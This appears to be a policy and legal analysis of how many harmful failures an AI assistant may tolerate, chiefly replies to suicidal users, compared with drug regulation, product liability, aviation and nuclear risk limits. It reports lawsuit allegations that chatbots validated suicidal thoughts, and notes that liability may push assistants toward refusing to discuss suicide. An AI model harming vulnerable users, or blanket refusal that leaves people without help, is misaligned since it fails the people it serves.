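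| Clozapine | Loss of white blood cells | 1 in 125 in the first year | People with schizophrenia that other drugs had not helped | Approved with blood tests |

Regulators were more lenient towards the vaccines with lower rates of harm, but across the whole table the rates barely predict the decisions. Clozapine's patients were very ill and had run out of alternatives, and a cheap test could detect the side effect in time. RotaShield's recipients were healthy, and nobody could tell in advance which infants it would harm. In the United States, rotavirus put tens of thousands of children in hospital each year but killed only 20 to 60, because most could get fluids quickly. Vaccinating all 4 million babies born each year with RotaShield would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception.

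Outside the United States, RotaShield might have been worth keeping despite the same rate of harm. Rotavirus was then killing around 440,000 children a year worldwide, or about 3,400 for every million births. If RotaShield had prevented only a third of those deaths, it would have saved more than 1,100 children per million vaccinated and caused about 100 cases of intussusception. The benefit would have outweighed the harm even if every case had been fatal. But the American decision effectively ended the vaccine's use everywhere, and its successors did not arrive until the mid-2000s. Withdrawing a product also harms people, although these harms are harder to see and no reporting system counts them.

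### What carries over to AI assistants

The example assistant's developer could tolerate fewer descriptions of suicide methods than responses that omit a crisis line, as regulators tolerate fewer deaths than headaches. It could also set different limits for different groups of users, because a failure rate across all messages can hide a higher rate in one group. Natalizumab's average risk was similarly of little use to patients until doctors could separate those with antibodies from those without.

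An AI developer could also weigh its assistant's benefits against its harms, but it would have to demonstrate those benefits, as a drug company must prove that its product works. The example assistant gives nearly 5 million acceptable responses a week about suicide or self-harm, but these are not necessarily helpful. The developer should compare using the assistant with what those users would have done otherwise. Some would have called a crisis line or a friend, and others would have talked to no one. Without knowing the proportions, the developer can't say whether the benefits justify 5,000 failures a week.

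Staged exposure works better for assistants than for drugs. If the developer released a new model to 1% of its users, 5 million people would send it about 50,000 messages about suicide or self-harm in the first week. At the old failure rate, the model would fail about 50 times, enough to detect a large change if graders can find the failures. A group of the size ICH recommends would be far too small. If 1,500 typical users tried the model for six months, they would send about 390 such messages, and there would be a 68% chance of seeing no failures. Only two or three of the 1,500 would belong to the 0.15% of users at highest risk.

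Other parts of drug regulation have no good equivalent for AI assistants. Clozapine's rate of harm was tolerable because a doctor chose the patients, ordered the tests and stopped the drug when needed. Most people use an assistant without a professional involved, and the assistant may not detect that a user is 14 or has a history of psychosis. There is also no standard dose, since one user may send two messages a week and another may send hundreds.

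AI assistants also change more quickly than drugs. Researchers could add up natalizumab cases for years because the drug given in 2012 was the same molecule as in 2006, whereas OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's August 2025 model within about two months. Evidence about an old model is still somewhat useful, but a developer that treats it as proof about the new one is assuming that the new model fails no more often, which it still needs to test.

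Randomized trials are a harder case. A developer can easily assign millions of users at random to two versions of a model, on a scale no drug company could afford, and compare how often each fails. But it can't easily find out which users were later hurt, and it seldom has a comparison group that uses no assistant. Drug regulators have almost the reverse problem, because they hear about some injuries but often lack good data on who took which drug. Incident reporting by developers, discussed later, only partly links responses to injuries.

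### What the FDA has done about generative AI

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. In November 2025 the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the panel discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The meeting did not cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

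According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee thought such a device could bring therapy to people who have none, but worried that it would miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice. Members wanted trials with a better comparison group than patients on a waiting list, and they wanted to know how often the device missed safety events. They also suggested starting under a clinician's supervision and gradually reducing it. The summary contains no figure for how many missed crises would be acceptable.

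Panel members saw a substantially higher risk in selling the device without a prescription, even to people who already had a diagnosis, and an even higher risk if the device also made the diagnosis. A version that diagnosed and treated several conditions seemed riskiest to them. They also demanded much stronger evidence for use by anyone aged 21 or under. A general-purpose assistant doesn't claim to diagnose or treat anyone, but people with many different conditions use it without a prescription, so in other respects it is close to the version the panel saw as riskiest.

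The speakers disagreed about whether chatbot therapy works. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association saw no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a randomized trial in which his team's chatbot, Therabot, improved symptoms of depression and anxiety. Staff monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial tested a chatbot under human supervision. Only about 100 people had access to Therabot from the start, too few to assess rare harms.

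Jacobson and Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen also disagreed about timing. Abrams warned that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He wanted the agency to examine the risk that a device's behavior will change before allowing it to go on sale. Jacobson thought developers should test their own models continuously while the FDA audits their testing.

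In August 2026 the FDA took up that question in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would rank a device's risk by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. It would test devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard examinations followed by evidence from clinical use. The discussion paper also recognizes that a device can do harm by sending either too many or too few people to emergency care.

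The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. Drug regulators already make that trade-off, but for products that stay the same. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's device center has raised the idea before but has been reluctant to act on it.

A small FDA pilot called TEMPO resembles the bargain. It lets makers offer certain devices to some Medicare patients before the agency has authorized them, while the makers collect data on the results. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy for depression and anxiety through phone calls with an AI voice. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*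 reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient and receives safety alerts in real time. The pilot therefore has a specified patient population and professional oversight, both of which general-purpose assistants lack.

As of September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but none that use generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The FDA had received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper by early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Formal policy could still be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A more basic gap, according to Lenz, is that the discussion paper covers at length how to test a device but does not explain how its maker should decide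 what result counts as a pass.

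## How product liability law judges a rare harm

American product liability law also sets no general limit on how many injuries a product may cause. After someone is hurt, a court decides whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. A product that hurts one user in ten million can be defective, while an ordinary kitchen knife is not, even though knives cut thousands of people a year. A developer's failure rate is therefore only evidence, and its weight depends on the kind of defect the injured person alleges.

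### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes US law in works called Restatements, which state courts may follow or reject. Section 2 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines three kinds of defect.

| Defect | When a product has it | Ordinary example | Possible example for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
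| Manufacturing | It departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care | A soda bottle with a hidden crack explodes | A reply describes a method of suicide, which the developer's rules forbid |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | A mower has no blade guard | The assistant has no way to break off a dangerous conversation |
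| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | A drug label omits a known side effect | Parents never learn that the safeguards weaken in long conversations |

Liability for manufacturing defects is *strict*, which means the maker pays however careful it was. A reason given in the Institute's commentary is that makers choose how much to spend on quality control, knowing that a predictable number of flawed units will reach customers, so they have in a sense decided how many people will get hurt. This reasoning fits AI developers well.

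Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A low failure rate can count against the developer here, because people are less likely to expect a rare danger. Under the *risk-utility test*, the court weighs the product's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer version the developer could have sold. A low failure rate helps the developer here, because the safer version would have less risk to remove.

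The *Restatement* prefers the risk-utility test and requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015. California, where many of the private suits against OpenAI are pending, has allowed either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). If the plaintiff there shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide, rely on both tests in their suit against OpenAI and argue that safer alternatives were feasible, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

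### The Hand formula

The risk-utility test resembles an older rule about negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with nobody on board to raise the alarm. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. He reasoned that an owner owes a precaution when its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, times the loss it would cause, *L*:

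*B* < *P* × *L*

Judges and juries rarely calculate this, but it describes the trade-off they make. Suppose the example assistant's developer is considering a checker, a second model that reads every draft reply about suicide or self-harm and replaces those that break the standard. The following values are invented:

- The checker stops half of all failures.
- One failing response in 100,000 leads to a death that an acceptable response would have avoided.
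- The loss from each death is $10 million.
- The checker costs $4 million a year in staff, plus a tenth of a cent per message.

The table compares the example assistant with a service that has 1% of its traffic and the same failure rate.

| Quantity, per year | Example assistant | Service with 1% of its traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about suicide or self-harm | 260 million | 2.6 million |
| Failures | 260,000 | 2,600 |
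| Expected deaths | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| Expected loss | $26 million | $260,000 |
| Loss the checker would prevent (*P* × *L*) | $13 million | $130,000 |
| Cost of the checker (*B*) | $4.26 million | About $4 million |

The example assistant's developer has a duty to provide the checker, but the smaller service does not. The checker prevents an expected loss of 5 cents per message in both services, but it costs the larger one 1.6 cents per message and the smaller one $1.54, because staff costs hardly change with the number of users. On these numbers, the checker becomes worth its cost at about 157 million weekly users. This is one reason a popular assistant might have to fail less often than an obscure one.

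The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows. If fewer than about 1 failure in 305,000 led to a death, the checker would cost more than it saved. The burden, *B*, also includes the checker's side effects. If it wrongly replaced 1% of acceptable replies, and each replacement deprived the user of help worth $5, *B* would rise by $13 million a year and the developer would no longer have a duty to use the checker.

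The formula also applies to one precaution at a time, not to the overall failure rate. With the checker in place, the example assistant would still fail 130,000 times a year, and the developer would have to do more only if another fix were worth its cost. Negligence law therefore allows whatever failure rate remains after the developer has made every fix worth its cost, and that rate falls as fixes get cheaper.

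### A stray response or a flaw in the design?

The Hand formula is no defense to a manufacturing defect. If a bottler ships one cracked bottle in a million, it must compensate the person that bottle injures, however many sound bottles it shipped. If a bad response is like the cracked bottle, a departure from the intended design, the developer may be strictly liable for every harm it causes, however low the rate. If it is more like a mower without a guard, a result of the design itself, the court will consider how often it happens and what the developer could have done instead.

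A bad reply is arguably a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the product's intended design. A developer's written standard that forbids describing methods of suicide looks like a statement of that design, and a reply that describes one departs from it. The user can't inspect a reply before reading it, just as a shopper can't see a hairline crack in a bottle. A developer that measures its failure rate also knows roughly how many bad replies it will send out, and the American Law Institute gives this kind of knowledge as its reason for making bottlers pay.

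A 2001 English case offers some support. The High Court considered claims by more than 100 people who had caught hepatitis C from donated blood. The suppliers knew that some bags carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which. The judge held them liable anyway, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. But he was applying European rules, and later English judges have criticized his reasoning.

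The opposing argument is that nothing went wrong in production. A cracked bottle differs from the bottles next to it, but every user of an assistant normally gets the same model, with the same chance of a bad reply. The developer chose the training and deliberately made the replies partly random. An ordinary software bug is also present in every copy, and lawyers usually treat it as a design issue. Strict liability for departures from a written standard would also punish developers for writing demanding standards. The example assistant's developer could escape liability for 4,450 failures a week by removing the requirement to give a crisis line's number from its standard.

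The plaintiff could respond that each reply is a separate product. But courts generally refuse to treat words as products, so this argument may fail before the court considers whether the reply was defective.

No court seems to have decided the issue for AI assistants. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists manufacturing defects among possible claims, alongside design and warnings, but the best-known plaintiffs, Matthew and Maria Raine, have not used that theory. They sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025, and the product claims in their *First Amended Complaint* are about design and warnings. Courthouse News quotes their allegation that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", and Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* quotes their argument that his death was "not a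 glitch or unforeseen edge case".

A design claim fits the Raines' evidence. They describe months of replies that validated their son's darkest thoughts, which is hard to explain as one stray reply. A design claim also makes the rest of ChatGPT's behavior relevant. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If one reply were a manufacturing defect, the 100 good ones would not excuse it, just as 100 sound bottles would not excuse a defective one. In a design case, the good replies are evidence of how well the safeguards worked, although the Raines can answer that safeguards that activate 100 times without stopping the conversation are badly designed.

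In theory, the same precautions are worth taking under either rule. A strictly liable developer would also buy the checker, because spending $4.26 million would save it $13 million in damages. But the remaining failures would still cause $13 million of expected loss each year, which falls on the developer under strict liability and on the injured users and their families under a negligence or risk-utility rule.

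### Whether an assistant is a product at all

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have long distinguished a physical object from the ideas in it. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges decided that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one.

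The leading ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company asked the federal court in Orlando, Florida, to dismiss the case. It argued that the chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

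In May 2025 the court let most of the case go ahead. It treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the characters wrote about sex and suicide, and also about the app's failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and its use of characters designed to seem human. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

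This distinction is easier to apply to a missing age check than to a bad answer. When the example assistant describes a method of suicide, its words cause the harm, but they result from how the developer trained the model. A plaintiff would probably do better to challenge the training, or the lack of a checker, than the answer itself.

The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory and notes that a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

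Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as part of a wider trend in which courts look at how software is designed and what it does, after similar rulings on social media. That seems right, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Garcia never had to prove that the app was defective or caused her son's death. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope, and thought these suits might destroy the AI industry.

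### Where the lawsuits stand

*Garcia* will not resolve the question, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties had 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy of CNN reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but could not immediately obtain the terms.

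*Raine v. OpenAI* has moved slowly. The Raines sued in August 2025. In February 2026 a judge joined their case with 11 others and paused all 12 until a new judge could take over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The petition to join the cases, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed, blames design choices such as a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to flatter users. In August 2026 the new judge was approving lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

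A federal case may produce a ruling sooner. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

State governments have also begun to sue, starting with Florida in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI, and its ten counts include negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Eight more states sued on October 14. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

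Oregon followed on November 17 with a suit for $2.035 billion in Multnomah County Circuit Court. The state accuses OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026). It also wants stronger safeguards (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). The case is less than three weeks old, and the allegations are unproven.

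Failure rates could also matter as evidence of deception. A state that accuses a company of misleading parents can compare the company's public statements with what it knew, and may not need to prove that the chatbot caused each injury. If the example assistant's developer advertised it as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed one failure in every 1,000 messages about suicide, the test results would be important evidence, even if no developer could have achieved a lower rate.

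Rates also matter in deciding what a company could foresee. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI may be right about one user, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users can predict roughly how many dangerous conversations it will have without knowing who will have them. Product designers routinely plan for risks of that kind.

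### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has answered some of these questions in Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software used over the internet. Assistants already on sale by then may also be covered, because the preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification is a software update. A major new model would probably count as a substantial modification, though courts will have to decide which changes are substantial enough.

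A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the product's intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive does not define manufacturing and design defects separately, so a European court has less need to decide whether a bad response departed from the assistant's design or resulted from it. The court can ask directly whether the public is entitled to expect an assistant that never describes a method of suicide, or only one that hardly ever does, but the directive gives no number for deciding this.

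It also leaves open a version of the *Garcia* problem. According to the preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old rules to a newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court decided that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is no different. An injured user could reply that the assistant produces the advice itself, whereas a newspaper only prints what a person wrote, so a bad answer is a malfunction of the software.

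The biggest change may be in what injured people have to prove. They still have to show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive helps them in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** If a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
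- **Presumed defect.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.
- **Presumed causation.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect.
- **Complex cases.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have the court presume it.

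The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. Unless a member state has restricted this defense, it can also prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defense will be difficult to establish for a failure that the developer has already measured.

Suppose a family in France sues the example assistant's developer and produces a chat log with a dangerous reply. The court could order the developer to disclose how often its tests found similar replies and which fixes it had rejected. This evidence would often be more informative than a system card. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the developer has, so a developer might be tempted not to measure its failure rate in order to have less to hand over. Other laws that require safety testing can reduce this temptation.

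### Liability as a price on harm

If courts made the example assistant's developer pay $10 million for every death its failures caused, the developer would owe about $26 million a year. Nobody would need to set a target failure rate, because the developer would save money by buying the checker and would keep buying fixes until the next one cost more than the damages it prevented. Liability would also cover kinds of failure that no regulator had thought of.

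This works only if the developer expects to pay for a large enough share of the harm it causes. If it expects to pay for one death in ten, the checker costs $4.26 million and saves only $1.3 million in damages. In this example, the developer would have to expect to pay for about a third of the deaths before the checker saved more than it cost.

Plaintiffs' main obstacle is proving causation. Courts normally require proof that a defect more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 300 people harm themselves after failing responses, and 200 of them would have done so anyway. The failures caused 100 injuries, but the chance that they caused any particular one is a third. If the plaintiffs have only these statistics, all 300 lose. If only 100 would have harmed themselves anyway, the chance is two-thirds, so all 300 could win, and the developer would pay for 100 injuries it did not cause.

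Chat logs can help distinguish people whom an assistant harmed from people who would have come to harm anyway, and they are more detailed than the evidence in most drug cases. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son feedback on a noose he had made. But OpenAI points to his statement that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Many people who discuss suicide with an assistant were already at risk, so this defense will come up often.

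A developer can't learn what a failure costs from the *Garcia* settlement without knowing its terms. Social media cases have the same problem. Snap and TikTok both settled with a young woman just before the first trial over social media addiction, and neither deal's terms were public, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026).

Delay also makes verdicts less useful to developers. Shamblin's parents blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced as ChatGPT's default model before they sued. A jury verdict in 2027 or later on a product from 2025 could still change how developers design new models, but it would come too late to correct the old model's failure rate.

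American juries can make up for some of the missing payments with *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's loss. George Mason University lists cases in which courts awarded them, including some against companies that knew of an increased risk and failed to run adequate safety studies. This gives developers a reason to test, since they may pay more in damages if they don't test than if they test and get a bad result.

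Liability can also push developers to make their assistants refuse to discuss suicide at all. If an assistant turned someone away and that person died for lack of help, the family would have no dangerous reply to show a court.

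## Setting a limit for each kind of failure

Courts usually decide whether a product was safe enough after it has hurt someone. Engineers who design airplanes and nuclear power stations need to know beforehand, so their regulators have set numerical limits. These limits are less scientific than they look, because people chose them partly from accident records and partly by guesswork. An AI developer that wants a limit will have to choose it in much the same way.

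### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the main American guidance on airliner systems, sorts failures by how bad their effects would be and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour | The same limit in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | May happen at least once in the life of each airplane |
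| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Unlikely on any one airplane, but may happen several times across many |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million | May happen a few times in the life of all airplanes of that type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in 1 billion | Should never happen in the life of all airplanes of that type |

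Each step up in severity lowers the limit a hundredfold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) expresses the strictest limit as one failure in 114,155 years of nonstop flying.

The one-in-a-billion limit dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. Catastrophic system failures should therefore together happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Checking this by adding up every possible failure was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion flight hours. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption.

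The FAA has kept the number because airplanes designed this way have been safe enough in service. It does not treat the number as a target for accidents, and it won't accept a calculation on its own if experience shows that the failure can happen. As a rule, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

These probabilities suit parts that break at rates engineers can measure. A mistake in an airplane's software, however, is present in every copy from the first flight. For complex software, the guidance relies on a development process that must be more rigorous the more serious a malfunction would be. An assistant's failures happen partly at random, at a rate a developer can try to measure, but they also come from training that every copy shares. Aviation's ranking of failures by severity therefore applies to assistants better than its probabilities do.

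### What British regulators consider tolerable

In 1986, after a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if people will live with it for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. An "acceptable" risk is one they would take more or less as it is.

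| Yearly risk of death for one person | What it marks | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that is tolerable for workers | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept, as in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that is tolerable for a member of the public near a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
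| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A proposal from a later inquiry, which HSE thought achievable |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home |

HSE based these numbers mostly on risks people already run. It made the public's limit ten times stricter than the workers' because it judged that the difference should be at least that large, but it gave no calculation to support this.

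Between the tolerable maximum and the broadly acceptable level, an operator must make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A plant that exposes its neighbors to a risk of 1 in 20,000 is under the maximum, but its operator still has to look for improvements. According to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the operator can reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Neither the courts nor ONR has defined "grossly", but ONR starts from a factor of 10 for high risks.

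ALARP can therefore require a developer to spend much more than the Hand formula would. Under the Hand formula, the checker for replies about suicide was worth buying at about 157 million weekly users. If the developer had to spend up to ten times the value of the loss prevented, it would have to buy the checker at about 15 million weekly users.

ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for security, because an intelligent attacker plans around the defenses. AI developers have a similar problem with *jailbreaks*, messages that people write to get around an assistant's rules. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can copy it the same day, so last month's failure rate poorly predicts this month's. A numerical limit therefore makes more sense for failures that ordinary users encounter than for failures caused by jailbreaks.

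### What AI developers use instead

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Their definitions are in their *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies on catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons and major cyberattacks. These frameworks are the fullest public statements of how much risk developers accept, but they do not cover everyday replies to suicidal users.

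*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades measure what companies wrote down, which may be less than what they do, and companies can revise their frameworks at any time.

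None of the 12 companies stated how much risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm could be before it would stop. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that could succeed.

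Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to a person building a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that capability is only a proxy for risk, since the danger also depends on who might misuse the model and what other obstacles they face. A capability threshold would be nearly useless for the failures in the example, because any capable language model could describe a method of suicide, and what matters is how often it does.

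Some developers judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. There is some reason for this, because withholding dangerous help prevents less harm if a rival's model already gives the same help to anyone who asks. European transport regulators use a similar rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

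But AI developers don't agree on what to compare a new model with. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, the state of the world at some earlier time, the developer's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps changing. If each of ten releases fails 10% more often than the one before, none looks much worse than its predecessor, but the last fails 2.6 times as often as the model that preceded all ten.

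### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

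Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires them to set criteria for accepting a risk and to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. It also calls for a safety margin that must allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss what a model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often omit this margin.

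The code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A developer may express its risk estimate as a probability and an amount of damage, or use a word such as "moderate". Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to public health, so the code could arguably cover dangerous replies to suicidal users, but it sets no limit for them.

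California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition would not cover deaths caused by thousands of bad replies to different people, even if more than 50 people died.

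Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk through a democratic process, as the FAA does for airplanes, and that developers should publish their own figures until regulators do. Companies now reveal their tolerance only through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders can rarely infer a number from those.

### Whether to limit the rate or the count

If the example assistant had twice as many users, its critical failures, in which it describes a method of suicide, would rise from 2,600 a year to 5,200. This would break a limit on the number of failures per year but not a limit on the failure rate, which would stay the same.

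Supporters of a rate limit can point out that no user is worse off and that twice as many people get the assistant's help. A cap on the count might do harm by making a good service turn people away. If the cap pushed a fifth of the original audience to a rival that fails twice as often, total critical failures would rise from 2,600 to 3,120. A cap for each company would also be easy to evade, since an owner could split one assistant into ten brands and claim ten allowances.

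Fairness is another reason to limit the risk to each person. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* describes an "equity-based" criterion, under which everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Regulators apply this by capping the risk to any one person, whatever the benefits to everyone else. A limit on the number of failures can't do that, because a small service could stay under a generous limit while exposing each of its few users to great danger.

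The first reason to limit the count is that more people get hurt as a service grows, even if the average user's risk does not change, and that unchanged risk is no comfort to the families of the additional victims. A developer's resources also grow with its audience. The checker costs a large service far less per message than a small one, so it is fair to expect more of the larger company.

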